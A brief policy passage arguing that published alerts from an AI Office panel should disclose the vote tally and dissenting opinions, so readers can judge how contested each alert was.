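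If the AI Office publishes an alert in full, it should include the vote and any dissenting opinions. An alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 deserves a different response from one that passed unanimously, and readers couldn't learn how close the vote was from the panel's reasons alone.
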